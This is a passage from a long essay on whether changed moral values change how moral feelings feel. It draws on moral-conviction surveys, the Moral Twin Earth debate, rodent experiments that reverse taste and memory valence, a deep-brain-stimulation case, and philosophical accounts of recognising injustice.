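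Three studies asked people about a strike by graduate assistants, an attempt to unionise a university's staff, and a compulsory exam for undergraduates. In all three, people with stronger convictions were more willing to become activists, and this was partly explained by their feeling obliged to act, but not by a belief that their actions would make a difference. Skitka and colleagues also report a combined analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and about 39,000 cases, in which stronger conviction was associated with more voting and activism. The relationship was equally strong on the political left and right.

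An experiment about punishment more directly compared people with opposite convictions. Participants read about a defendant who was either killed by vigilantes before his trial or executed after a fair one. People who were sure of his guilt thought his death was fair, and people who were sure of his innocence thought it was unfair. Neither group cared whether he had received a trial, which mattered to participants only when his guilt was unclear.

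Emotions about an issue can differ sharply between the two sides. When the Iraq war began in 2003, people with strong moral convictions about it had stronger emotions than others on their side, positive among supporters and negative among opponents. These emotions were about the war, not about the duty to support or oppose it. The supporters were getting what they wanted, and if the invasion had been called off, they might have been as angry as their opponents were when it went ahead.

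Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, tested whether people's moral convictions express who they are as individuals or which groups they belong to. Two of their studies had 320 and 364 participants in the United States, and a third had 300 from the United States and India. In all three, the more a person thought an attitude expressed her individual identity, the more moral conviction she had about it. Expressing a group identity did not independently predict conviction. The pattern held across six issues and in both countries, which suggests that moral conviction has a similar connection to the self in different settings. This result is weaker evidence about people on opposite sides of the same issue.

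*Moral absolutism drives support for bans* (2025) reports that among people who think a practice is immoral, conservatives are more likely than liberals to want it banned, and attributes this to conservatives' more absolute view of morality. Dolan (2025), in *New psychology research finds leftist causes widely seen as more moral*, describes two Spanish studies in which people across the political spectrum tended to find left-wing causes more morally compelling. These results concern what people do with a moral judgement and how strongly a cause appeals to them, so they don't show whether both sides have the same feeling.

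### What a rating leaves out

Suppose Maria thinks abortion is murder and Beth thinks banning it is a grave injustice. Asked how far their position reflects their core moral beliefs, both circle 5. Maria may feel a solemn duty to protect the unborn, while Beth may feel anger on behalf of women she knows. Or Maria may know what she believes without feeling much at that moment. Their scores would be the same in either case, so the scores don't show whether the two women feel the same sense of duty.

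Skitka and colleagues call moral conviction a "meta-perception", a person's view of one of her own attitudes, so the question asks about that view rather than how the attitude feels. They assume that people can tell how far an attitude reflects their moral convictions, and cite evidence that children as young as 39 months distinguish moral rules from conventions. That is good evidence that people can sort their attitudes into moral and non-moral ones. But a child can know that hitting is a different kind of wrong from eating with her fingers without being able to compare how the two feel.

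More detailed questions would help somewhat. Researchers could ask Maria and Beth whether they feel pulled or pushed, angry or calm, and whether the demand seems to come from outside them. If their answers consistently differed, that would be some evidence that their experiences differ. Consistently similar answers would be harder to interpret, because people learn words such as "duty" and "guilt" from what others do and say in particular situations. If Silas had always called his itch a sense of duty, he might give the same answers as everyone else.

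Physical measurements have a similar limitation because they can't always distinguish one emotion from another. People with stronger moral convictions about an issue show greater skin conductance, a sign of arousal, when they think about it, but fear and delight can both increase skin conductance.

Still, the research is relevant to feeling. People on opposed sides describe similar obligations, and their convictions have many of the same effects. If a feeling depends on its functional role, this is evidence that their senses of duty are similar. But if a feeling depends on what it represents, Maria's sense of duty could differ from Beth's even if every result is correct.

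### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers have imagined a community that applies its moral words in response to different things than we do. The idea builds on Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water, and is called "water" by the inhabitants, but isn't H2O. The usual view is that their word refers to that liquid while ours refers to H2O, so if an Earthling and a native argued about whether a glass of it contained "water", they would be talking about different substances.

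On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "good" much as we do. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that they tend to do what they judge to be right and give these judgements special importance when deciding how to act. But a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose our use of "right" ultimately responds to which act does the most good, while theirs responds to whether an act respects each person. They would say it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, and we might say it is right.

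In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the thought experiment as an objection to Richard Boyd's theory of meaning, on which a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates its use. If Boyd were right, "right" would refer to one property on Earth and another on Twin Earth, and our argument with the twins about the trolley would be merely verbal. It seems obvious to Horgan and Timmons that we would really disagree, so they conclude that causal regulation doesn't fix what "right" means. According to *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), they expect that a similar thought experiment could challenge any naturalist theory of how moral words get their reference. Yudkowsky's view of "fair" faces a similar objection, since he thinks that people who use the word for different rules simply want different things.

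Other philosophers, including Levy in *Moore on Twin Earth*, reject the argument. *Moral Twin Earth* considers a reply, based on David Merli's work, that what moral words refer to depends on more than a community's actual practices, since those may be irrational. If we and the twins would agree after correcting our mistakes, "right" might refer to the same property on both planets.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that "right" can keep its meaning when people apply it to different acts and a different property regulates its use. Judging an act right might still feel different on the two planets, because the story describes what the twins' moral judgements do but not what it is like to make them. The twins might feel guilt more readily than we do and pity less readily, and we could still translate their word as "right". If we would accept that translation even after learning that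 their sense of duty felt like an itch, then the shared meaning is poor evidence that their sense of duty feels like ours.

The argument bears indirectly on Ana, who now feels drawn to leave Mr Costa on his doorstep. One reason to expect her pull to feel new combined a causal theory of content with the view that what a feeling is about determines how it feels. Horgan and Timmons's argument is against a causal theory of what moral words mean. If it works, we may also doubt that a change of cause is enough to change what a feeling of rightness is about, which weakens this reason to expect a new feeling. But feelings may get their content more simply than words do. Thirst seems to be about water because of how it normally arises and what it makes an animal do, whether or not anyone argues about thirst.

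In a recent version of the debate, *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what the twins call "right", and must decide which knowledge to consult. Learning more about either standard wouldn't by itself settle the choice. In practice, the visitor might follow whichever standard felt binding. The surgeon's patient could be in a similar position if she remembered her old values perfectly. If only paperclips now felt binding to her, she would still know what she used to call right, but would feel no more obligated to do it than Silas does after learning the correct moral theory.

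## What happens when a brain's likes and dislikes are reversed?

The surgeon who rewires people's motives is imaginary, but neuroscientists have performed simpler versions of his operation on mice and rats. They have made sweet drinks repellent, turned a frightening memory into an attractive one and led rats to seek out electric shocks. Doctors treating a man for obsessive-compulsive disorder also seem to have changed his taste in music by accident. None of these interventions targeted a moral value, but they can suggest whether an animal whose likes have changed still evaluates things with its old system, as it would if the surgeon had only connected a common signal to new triggers.

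### Sweet drinks that repel

Mice like sugar and dislike quinine, the bitter substance in tonic water. For a mouse, a taste has both an identity, such as sweet or bitter, and a valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. In *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018) changed the valence of tastes and tested whether mice that had lost their preferences could still tell the tastes apart.

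The taste cortex of a mouse has separate areas for sweet and bitter. The team traced nerve fibres from both areas to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion and motivation. Most of the sweet fibres ended in one part of the amygdala and most of the bitter fibres in another. The team then used a technique called optogenetics to make the fibres sensitive to light, so that a laser could switch them on. Each time a mouse licked the drinking spout, the laser turned on.

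| Drink | Pathway the laser stimulated | Number of mice | How much they licked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Sweet | 24 | Much more than for water alone |
| Water | Bitter | 21 | Much less than for water alone |
| Sweet solution | Bitter | 6 | About as little as for a bitter solution |
| Bitter solution | Sweet | 12 | About as much as for water, but less than for a sweet solution |

The effects in the last two rows, which draw on the supplementary statistics of Wang and colleagues, are asymmetric. Stimulating the bitter pathway made a sweet drink about as unwelcome to the mice as a bitter one, but stimulating the sweet pathway only made a bitter drink acceptable. Perhaps the bitterness still repelled the mice and the added attraction cancelled it out, which would mean their response to the drink was mixed rather than reversed.

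The researchers also silenced the amygdala with a drug. The mice then lost most of their preference for sweet solutions and aversion to bitter ones, but they could still tell the two apart. Eight of them had learned to lick after tasting something bitter and to hold back after tasting something sweet, the opposite of what mice naturally do. Before the drug, they responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, and silencing the amygdala made no significant difference.

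These mice resemble the woman in the LessWrong discussion who would have "taste, but not tastiness". In the Kavli Foundation's *No More Sweet Tooth?*, Li Wang likens the result to eating your favourite chocolate cake without enjoying it. That is a natural reading, but the licking data don't establish it. A mouse might stop seeking out sugar because it no longer enjoys the taste, or because it still enjoys the taste but has lost the drive to get more.

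The laser reversed the mouse's response to a sweet drink, making the drink repellent, by using the pathway that normally makes the mouse reject bitter things. This gave an aversion the mouse already had a new target, without replacing anything. Silencing the amygdala instead removed likes and dislikes without supplying others.

*Neuroscience of taste* describes an earlier experiment in which Lee and colleagues engineered mice so that nerve fibres for sweetness connected to cells that detect bitter substances, and fibres for bitterness connected to cells that detect sweet ones. The mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. If the way something tastes depends on which fibres carry the signal, a bitter substance such as quinine may taste sweet to these mice. By contrast, when Wang's team stimulated the sweet pathway to the amygdala, a mouse may still have tasted bitterness but found it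 less unpleasant than usual. A mouse that drinks a bitter solution could be having either experience.

A taste's identity and valence may also be less separate than the silencing experiment suggests. According to *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons in the medial septum*, attractive and aversive tastes already activate separate neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that comes before the cortex. So some of a taste's valence could survive when the amygdala is silent. But *From perception to valence*, a study of fruit flies, supports the broader division. It describes growing evidence that early stages of taste processing register qualities such as sweetness, and later stages assign a valence and update it.

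### A frightening memory that became attractive

A mouse's liking for sugar is innate, but its attitude to a place depends on what has happened there. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, took a memory of a bad experience and attached it to a good one. An *engram* is the group of cells that store a particular memory. The team made engram cells sensitive to light in male mice, either in the hippocampus, which stores information about places, or in the basolateral amygdala. The main experiment went as follows:

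1. A mouse received four electric shocks to its feet in a box. The cells that were active during this experience became sensitive to light.
2. Two days later, the mouse explored a different enclosure. A laser reactivated the cells whenever it entered one end, and it avoided that end, although nothing bad had ever happened there.
3. After another two days, the mouse spent twelve minutes with two females while the laser reactivated the same cells.
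4. Finally, the mouse explored the enclosure again, and the researchers measured whether the laser now attracted it.

When the engram cells were in the hippocampus, the laser became attractive. Control mice that had received the laser light in the third step but had met no females were not attracted to it. When the cells were in the amygdala, the laser did not become attractive, and in a separate test those mice avoided it as much as before. In the reverse experiment, a memory of time with a female became repellent when the researchers reactivated its hippocampal cells during shocks, but not when they reactivated its amygdala cells.

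The switch also affected how the mice reacted to the real place. When mice with switched hippocampal memories returned to the box where they had received the shocks, they froze in fear less than on the day of the shocks, though they had not been in it since. They also spent more time sniffing than the other groups, as male mice do around signs of a female.

When the researchers activated the hippocampal cells after a switch, fewer of the amygdala cells from the original experience became active again, although the total number of active amygdala cells was about the same. They inferred that the memory now activated a new group of amygdala cells. In their view, each amygdala cell can drive either fear or reward, but not both. RIKEN (2014), one of the institutes involved, described the hippocampal memory itself as neutral.

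Reactivating the memory of the box went from repelling the mice to attracting them, so their response to the memory reversed. In the box itself, they only showed less fear. The change in their brains looks more like retargeting than reversal, because the memory partly lost its connection with cells for fear and gained one with cells for reward, and both kinds of cell already existed. Suppose a woman who nearly drowned in a lake as a child falls in love beside it thirty years later. If her brain changed in the same way, we would expect her to feel towards the lake an attraction she had already felt towards other things.

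Each test in the experiment could detect only avoidance or only attraction, so the researchers had to combine results from different tests. A single twelve-minute session also can't show that amygdala cells never switch. The hippocampal memory may not be entirely neutral. Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, claim that different hippocampal cells take part in good and bad memories.

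More recent recordings fit the idea of neutrality better. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes a study by Biane and colleagues, who recorded activity in another part of the hippocampus. That region's response to a given stimulus stayed stable even when training reversed the stimulus's valence. This suggests that part of the brain keeps representing the same thing while the animal's attitude to it changes.

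### Wanting what disgusts and what hurts

Both experiments measured what the mice approached or avoided. That may not reveal what they enjoyed, because attraction and pleasure seem to be partly separate in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues use "wanting" for the pull that a reward, or a sign of one, exerts on an animal, and "liking" for the animal's reaction to the pleasure of the reward. An addict, for example, may feel driven to take a drug he hardly enjoys any more.

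*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" in this sense can be conscious or unconscious, and pleasant or not. It is therefore not the same as what Nora feels about her cup of tea, and a rat could "want" something without feeling drawn to it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied rats whose response to a signal reversed overnight. Each time one metal lever came out of the wall, the rat received a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar water. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

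After the rats had received at least fifty squirts of salt, the researchers gave them injections that mimicked a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats approached it at once and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They had always found the salt disgusting, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now taste good.

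Their "liking" appeared to reverse too. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something disgusting. In the new state, more than 80 per cent of them made the positive movements in response to the lever alone. When they received the salt water later that day, they made forty times as many positive movements as on any earlier day, and their signs of disgust fell to less than half the previous level. Once their sodium was back to normal, the lever lost some of its appeal.

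This change didn't require a new evaluator, because a rat's brain already has ways of making salt attractive when the body needs it, even if a laboratory rat never uses them. People go through milder changes of the same kind every day. Food becomes more pleasant when we are hungry, and coolness when we are hot, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls *alliesthesia*. A runner may find lukewarm water delicious after a race and dull an hour later. She would usually say that the water had given her more pleasure after the race, not an unfamiliar kind of pleasure.

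The rats' reversal was more extreme, and some disgust remained. The salt may have tasted the same as before but become pleasant, or its taste may have changed. Or the rats may have found it pleasant and disgusting at the same time, as some people do with strong cheese.

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used light to stimulate the central amygdala of rats whenever the rats encountered a particular object. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar pursued only sugar, and rats that received it with cocaine pursued only cocaine. For a third group, the object was a metal rod that gave painful shocks, and these rats repeatedly shocked themselves.

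In a follow-up study, *Wanting what hurts*, the rats hovered over the rod and kept touching it with their paws, noses and mouths. They climbed over a large obstacle to reach it and sought out signals associated with the shocks. In the earlier study, their attraction to the rod involved brain circuits that normally respond to rewards. So an existing "wanting" system seems to have acquired a new target, which makes this another case of retargeting.

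This behaviour doesn't show that the rats enjoyed the shocks. They may have felt pain and been drawn to the rod anyway. If so, whether they desired the rod depends on which theory of desire is right. On Smithies's theory, a rat would desire it only if it took pleasure in the thought of touching it, or displeasure in the thought of not touching it. On Peterson's, the rat would only have to experience attraction to the rod. But if "wanting" can be unconscious, the rats may not have experienced any attraction.

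This possibility matters for Ana, who after her operation took up the idea of leaving Mr Costa on his doorstep. If the surgeon had redirected only her "wanting", she might walk away from his house without pleasure, and perhaps without any sense that leaving was good. Her new motive would lack a feeling that the old one had. She might describe it as a compulsion, even though the same brain circuits had previously drawn her towards keeping promises.

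### A sudden love of Johnny Cash

Unlike rats, patients can describe an attraction. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) reports on Mr B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Within six months, his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild. He felt calm and confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

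Music had never been important to him. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best, followed by the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years, without ever tiring of it. While his favourite songs played, he paced the room and felt like the hero of a film.

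When the batteries ran down or the stimulators went off by accident, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to old favourites such as the Rolling Stones. Mantione and colleagues take this as evidence that the stimulation directly affected his taste. It also suggests that the operation had not erased his old preferences.

Mr B.'s enjoyment of music moved from one set of songs to another, and it also became much stronger. The pleasure may also have had a new component. Mr B. thought that Johnny Cash went together with the stimulation, and the researchers consider whether the songs appealed to him because they matched his confident new image of himself. The Rolling Stones may never have made him feel like a hero, so his experience as a whole could be new even if the musical pleasure in it was familiar.

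The researchers think Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash was not a new obsession, because he felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort when something stopped him. They are less sure how the stimulation changed his taste. The nucleus accumbens may encode musical preferences, or the current may have changed how that region worked with the parts of the cortex that process rhythm and tone. Mr B. was particularly struck by the rhythm of the songs and the depth of Cash's voice.

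He is only one patient, and the new preference appeared months after the operation, when much else in his life had changed. The stimulation stopped at unplanned times, and the paper describes no test in which he didn't know whether it was on. The researchers also don't report asking him whether being moved by Cash felt like being moved by the Rolling Stones. They could have played him both with the current on and off and asked him to compare the feelings, though his answers would have depended partly on how well he remembered each feeling.

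### Bob's disgust

A commenter on *By Which It May Be Judged* gives an example closer to morality. Bob decides many moral questions by asking whether something disgusts him. He is disgusted by faeces, rotten fruit, corpses, maggots and men kissing men. The disgust feels the same each time, and brain scans show that all of these things activate his insula, a region of the cortex, in basically the same way. Then aversion therapy, or some other treatment, stops his insula from responding when he sees men kissing.

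The commenter imagines that Bob would remember having been disgusted without feeling disgusted again. His views on same-sex marriage would have changed, and he would know it. His disgust would have lost one object without gaining another, so this isn't retargeting. It isn't a full reversal either, because the treatment need not make the sight of men kissing attractive to him. Maggots would presumably disgust him as much as before.

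Bob is imaginary, so his case can't tell us what would really happen, but it illustrates how a moral opinion could change because a feeling stopped responding to something, while the feeling itself stayed the same. The commenter doubts that Bob's disgust would feel different if a therapist did the opposite and made paperclips activate his insula. If activity in the insula *is* disgust, changing what triggers it gives us no obvious reason to expect a different feeling.

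Another commenter objects to identifying disgust with activity in the insula. The two may occur together, but nobody knows whether the activity is enough to produce the feeling, or which changes elsewhere in the brain would alter it. For all we know, people feel disgust when the insula suppresses activity in another region, which a scan of the insula alone wouldn't show.

Experiments on taste support this caution. In mice, the taste cortex is part of the insula, and it responds to sweetness as well as bitterness. Stimulating its bitter area normally makes a mouse stop licking, but this didn't happen when Wang and colleagues silenced the amygdala. They tested this in only three mice, and a mouse's aversion to bitterness may be quite unlike Bob's disgust at a corpse. Still, activity in the insula apparently doesn't produce aversive behaviour on its own.

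However, the first commenter's argument doesn't require disgust to depend on the insula alone. Even if disgust depends on the insula, the amygdala and several other regions working together, a therapist might change only what activates them. We could then still expect Bob's disgust to feel the same, provided that its feel depends on the response and not on its triggers. The objection shows that locating a feeling in one region is too simple, but not that a new trigger would change the feeling.

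The same commenter also notes that hypnotists can make people feel disgusted by harmless things, and has never seen anyone suggest that this disgust feels different from the usual kind. The objector replies that people may describe their feelings unreliably under hypnosis and misremember them afterwards. Some people even contradict themselves while hypnotised. The absence of reports of a difference is also weak evidence, because someone who felt sick at the sight of a teacup would probably complain about the teacup, and might compare her disgust with other disgust only if asked.

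### Do different pleasures share a signal?

Bob's scans raise the more general question of whether everything that attracts an animal produces the same signal, which a new object could come to trigger, or whether each thing produces its own.

Some evidence suggests that different likes share a signal in the brain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* measured the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of rats. When rats with normal sodium levels tasted salty water, this activity fell below its usual level. When rats short of sodium tasted it, the activity rose sharply, to higher peaks than when rats tasted sugar. These neurons can therefore respond strongly to two different tastes, depending on what the animal needs. The brain circuits that Warlow and colleagues found behind their rats' attraction to the shock rod also respond to ordinary rewards.

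Other signals are more specific. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes recordings in which sugar and the smell of female urine activated separate groups of cells in the hippocampus, although both attract male mice. This is compatible with the other results, because one part of the brain may register what a thing is while another registers something more general about its value. A mouse's experiences of sugar and of the smell could then share a feeling of attraction but differ in almost every other way.

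But Berridge and his colleagues link dopamine mainly with "wanting" rather than pleasure. The shared dopamine activity might explain why a rat pursues both sugar and salt, but it doesn't show that the rat enjoys them in the same way. The activity might even occur without any feeling.

A scan that measures only total activity can also miss a change in which cells are active. In the experiment on frightening memories, about the same proportion of amygdala cells was active whether or not the researchers had switched the memory. They could tell that the memory was activating different cells only by identifying individual cells. So when a scan shows that maggots and kissing men activate Bob's insula to the same degree, the active cells could still differ.

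But different cells could still produce the same feeling. A red light on your left and a red light on your right activate different cells in the visual cortex, yet both can look the same shade of red. To tell whether two patterns of activity feel the same, researchers would first need to know which features of the activity determine how an experience feels.

### From brain activity to feeling

Behaviour is an even less reliable guide. The mice with silenced amygdalas still reacted slightly to sweet and bitter tastes, which Wang and colleagues think were probably immediate responses from the brainstem. Other researchers have observed such responses in rats whose brainstems had been disconnected from the higher parts of their brains, and those rats may have felt nothing. A healthy rat that licks its paws after tasting sugar probably feels pleasure, but the licking alone doesn't prove it.

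Complete knowledge of the brain would help but would not settle every dispute. Suppose a scan of every cell in Ana's brain showed that, once her brain had registered which act she was considering, the same cells fired in the same way on Monday and Wednesday. Someone who thinks that feelings depend on the activity of living tissue would conclude that the pull felt the same on both days, but a pure representationalist who accepts a causal theory of content could still disagree. Nothing else in the scan would decide between them.

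Mice, rats and Mr B. all acquired surprising new preferences without gaining a new system for evaluating things. If ordinary changes of value work similarly, the convert's brain probably attached an existing response to the sabbath. The convert could still have a new feeling, but it would need some other explanation, such as a new combination of old responses.

Neuroscientists mostly find retargeting because that is what their methods can produce. They can excite cells, silence them or change the connections between them, but they can't yet replace the parts of a mouse's brain that make things attractive with those of an octopus. So we can't conclude from their results that replacement never happens or that it would make no difference to experience.

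## Does seeing an injustice for the first time change what injustice feels like?

Ruth has stayed in hotels for years without thinking much about the people who clean her room. Then her niece takes a job as a hotel cleaner and tells her that she is paid for six hours a day, although the rooms take eight. Ruth is furious. She starts to notice cleaners hurrying along corridors and to wonder what they earn. Her anger seems the same as the anger she felt twenty years ago, when an employer cheated her out of her holiday pay.

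The commenter on *By Which It May Be Judged* who imagined the paperclip implant compared its effect to cases like Ruth's. On this view, the implant needn't change what rightness feels like to the woman, just as coming to recognize a group's suffering needn't change what injustice itself feels like to you. The comparison works only if learning about an injustice leaves that feeling unchanged and the implant changes the woman in much the same way as learning would.

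Ruth's case is easy because she already thought it unjust to make people work for nothing and lacked only a fact about hotels. Other people change more when they learn to see an injustice.

### When the facts change a feeling

Kriegel describes an author who is angry after a journal rejects his paper because of a dismissive, vaguely malicious report by an anonymous referee. Months later, a mutual friend tells him who the referee was and that she knew the paper was his. He has long suspected her of resenting him, probably over a grant he won at her expense fifteen years ago. Kriegel thinks the author's anger will now acquire "a new quality", which he calls indignation. The rejection now seems to him bad in itself, not just bad for him.

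The author's values haven't changed, since he presumably always thought that referees shouldn't use their reports to take revenge. So learning a fact can change how someone feels about an event without changing his values. But the quality is probably new only to his feelings about this rejection. He has probably been indignant before, perhaps about a plagiarist, and Kriegel expects his readers to recognise the feeling.

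Ruth's anger has a new object. The author is still thinking about the same referee and the same rejection, but his attitude to them has changed, which is where Kriegel's attitudinal theory locates the difference. Kriegel also says that people who are indignant about a wrong done to themselves are often angry too. The author may never have felt this exact mixture before, even if he has felt both emotions.

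The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described a change that requires no new facts. A mother thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and rather childish, though the mother always behaves perfectly towards her. But the mother suspects herself of being snobbish and jealous, so she makes an effort to look again. Gradually, the daughter-in-law comes to seem spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish. The daughter-in-law may have died by then, so the change needn't be due to anything she has done.

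The mother's irritation has turned into delight, a feeling she already knew. Her standards may not have changed much either. She no longer thinks her daughter-in-law is vulgar, but she hasn't come to think vulgarity is good. Her reason for looking again, that jealous people tend to judge unfairly, is one she would always have accepted.

The mother might instead have talked herself into liking her daughter-in-law because it made family lunches easier, and her delight could have felt the same. Whether she has learned to see the young woman justly depends on what the young woman is like and on why the mother changed her mind. She can't discover either by examining her delight.

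### The same facts in a new light

*Toward a Phenomenology of Feminist Consciousness* (Bartky, 1975) describes a deeper change. Bartky says that feminists notice what other people notice but "are aware of the same things differently". For example, a woman may know that men earn more than she does for the same work and think this is fair. If she becomes a feminist, she sees it as exploitation and something to fight.

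According to Bartky, the feminist's new attitude is part of how she sees things, not something added to the old way of seeing "like frosting on a cake". She hears the compliment "You don't think like a woman" as an insult. Bartky goes Christmas shopping in a cheerful mood and, among the chemistry sets and miniature ironing boards, wonders whether to send her nephew the doll and her niece the construction set. She worries that the boy will be offended and that her family will think she is a crank. In the end, she sends them both musical instruments.

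Bartky's experience as a whole has clearly changed. She describes a constant wariness, in which a feminist anticipates insults and also watches her own anger in case it bursts out. She also describes joy in a new sense of power and solidarity with other women. But a woman could have had all these feelings before becoming a feminist. She may have been wary when walking home at night or living with a bad-tempered father. The difference may be that she now also feels wary in department stores and at work, and feels joy at the same time.

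The commenter could accept all of this, because the comparison was about the experience of injustice as such. Bartky's account is a bigger problem for the assumption that learning leaves a person's standards unchanged. The woman who thought the unequal pay was fair already knew the facts about it. She may have believed in equal pay for equal work without applying the principle to herself. Or she may have believed that a good woman puts other people's interests first, and now she doubts it. Bartky says that a feminist can find herself between two moral outlooks, no longer sure what kind of person she ought to be. Bartky complains that the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House* decides too easily to leave her husband and children.

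Some feminists developed this new way of seeing in small discussion groups, a practice they called consciousness-raising. In *Consciousness-Raising*, Lobo suggests thinking of it as a project of acknowledgment, though it still claims to provide knowledge. This fits the underpaid woman quite well, because she knew what she earned but hadn't acknowledged what it meant.

Bartky thinks of the change as discovering the truth, and writes that the scales fall from our eyes. But she also says that feminist consciousness is a little like paranoia. When her colleagues ignore a suggestion she makes, she often can't tell whether the suggestion was poor or they ignored it because she is a woman. A man who becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might also feel that the scales have fallen from his eyes, and the surgeon could presumably give his patient the same feeling about paperclips.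 So the feeling of having discovered something is weak evidence that one has.

### Can people learn to see wrongness?

Bartky writes about injustice as though it became visible. Some philosophers believe people can literally see moral qualities such as wrongness, and one of their arguments draws on Susanna Siegel's pine tree example.

Siegel is interested in whether vision presents only features such as colours, shapes and movement, or also presents things as pines or cars. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she doesn't think we can find out just by attending carefully to what we see. She therefore uses a *contrast argument*:

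1. A walker looks at a forest before she has learned to recognise pines.
2. She looks at it again after she has learned to recognise them.
3. Her experience as a whole is different the second time, because the pines now seem familiar.
4. The best explanation is that her visual experience now presents some of the trees as pines.

The fourth step is the controversial one. The walker might see exactly what she saw before and also have a feeling of familiarity. She already has that feeling whenever she meets a friend, so learning to recognise pines may be another case in which an old feeling gains a new object.

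The moral version of the argument uses Gilbert Harman's example. You come round a corner as some hoodlums are setting fire to a cat, and "you can see that it is wrong". Most earlier philosophers would have said that you see the flames and the cat, and judge the act wrong. W. D. Ross, for example, thought that an act is right because of its other features, and that we don't perceive its rightness the way we perceive a patch of yellow.

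Preston Werner compares two witnesses to the burning. Norma responds with ordinary empathy, while Pathos is incapable of it. Their experiences differ, and Werner thinks the best explanation is that Norma's visual experience presents the wrongness of the act. Pekka Väyrynen replies that even if Norma's experience as a whole includes the wrongness, the visual part of it might not. He thinks a simpler explanation is that her upbringing and other beliefs lead her to move instantly from what she sees to a moral judgement. Horgan and Timmons doubt that introspection can settle such questions, even with the help of contrast arguments.

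Werner's view is more plausible for the burning cat than for Ruth's hotel. A properly paid cleaner would push her trolley down the corridor in the same way, so Ruth can't see the injustice without knowing about the wages. Many injustices depend on contracts, laws or past events that nobody on the scene can see.

For the commenter's purposes, it may not matter who is right. If Väyrynen is right, Ruth sees what she always saw and then judges it differently. If vision can present injustice, Ruth may come to see it when a cleaner hurries past, and a pure representationalist would expect the sight to feel different. But her experience had already represented injustice when she opened the envelope with her short pay, so her experience of the corridor would have changed by including something she had already experienced elsewhere.

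The commenter's claim would fail for someone who had never experienced injustice. If a doctor gave Pathos the capacity for empathy, he might feel something entirely new the next time he saw an animal in pain, as Mary does when she first sees red. A small child must also feel moral anger for the first time. But Pathos and the child would be gaining a capacity that Ruth already has.

### How feelings take part in learning

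McGrath discusses an example that James Hutton uses to argue that moral experiences are emotions. Fred thinks that slavery would be justified if it produced more happiness than the alternatives. Then he watches *Roots*, a television drama about an enslaved family, and changes his mind. Barney, who can't feel emotions, watches it too, but his opinion doesn't change.

It isn't clear what Fred has learned. He may have realised how terrible it is to be sold away from one's family, in which case he has only corrected his estimate of how much unhappiness slavery causes. But if he now thinks slavery would be wrong however much happiness it produced, his standard has changed as well. The film may have given him a reason to change it by showing him what slavery does to people. Or it may have swayed him without giving him a reason, as a skilful director can also make an audience admire a tyrant. One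 rough test is whether Fred would keep his new opinion after learning how the director produced the effect.

McGrath suggests how feelings could help people learn. She cites evidence that children as young as fifteen months are surprised when they see something morally "off", which makes them look at it longer. She thinks moral education probably consists of training and extending this reaction, so that a child learns to notice what matters morally and respond with the right feelings.

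If McGrath is right, ordinary moral education involves a lot of retargeting. A girl who already reacts when someone snatches her toy learns to react when someone snatches another child's. This supports the commenter's view, because parents would be doing gradually what the surgeon does in an afternoon. But a toddler's surprise probably doesn't feel much like an adult's indignation, so years of training may change how the reaction feels as well as what triggers it.

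Some people who give up meat for moral reasons come to find it disgusting. Suppose Helen gives up meat because she has come to care about farm animals. At first she misses bacon, but after a year the smell of it makes her feel sick. She has always found rotten meat disgusting, so she may have the same feeling about a new object. But her response to bacon has also reversed, since it used to attract her.

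Helen's brother feels sick at the same smell because a sausage once gave him food poisoning. Helen's disgust began with a moral reason, but that doesn't show that it feels different from his. She may also feel some moral satisfaction when she pushes the plate away, but her nausea could be just like her brother's.

A feeling that began for reasons can also stop responding to them. If a company grew bacon from cells without harming any pigs, Helen might decide that there was nothing wrong with eating it and still be unable to swallow it. Her disgust would have started as part of a change she had good reason to make, but it would now be no more responsive to reasons than her brother's. Bob's case is the opposite, because aversion therapy removed his disgust at men kissing without giving him any reason to think differently about it.

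### Does understanding suffering change what we want?

The commenter's example was about suffering, which may be a special case. Some philosophers argue that anyone who really understood another person's suffering would want it to stop. If they are right, a person who learned enough about someone's suffering would not need a separate change of motive to care about it.

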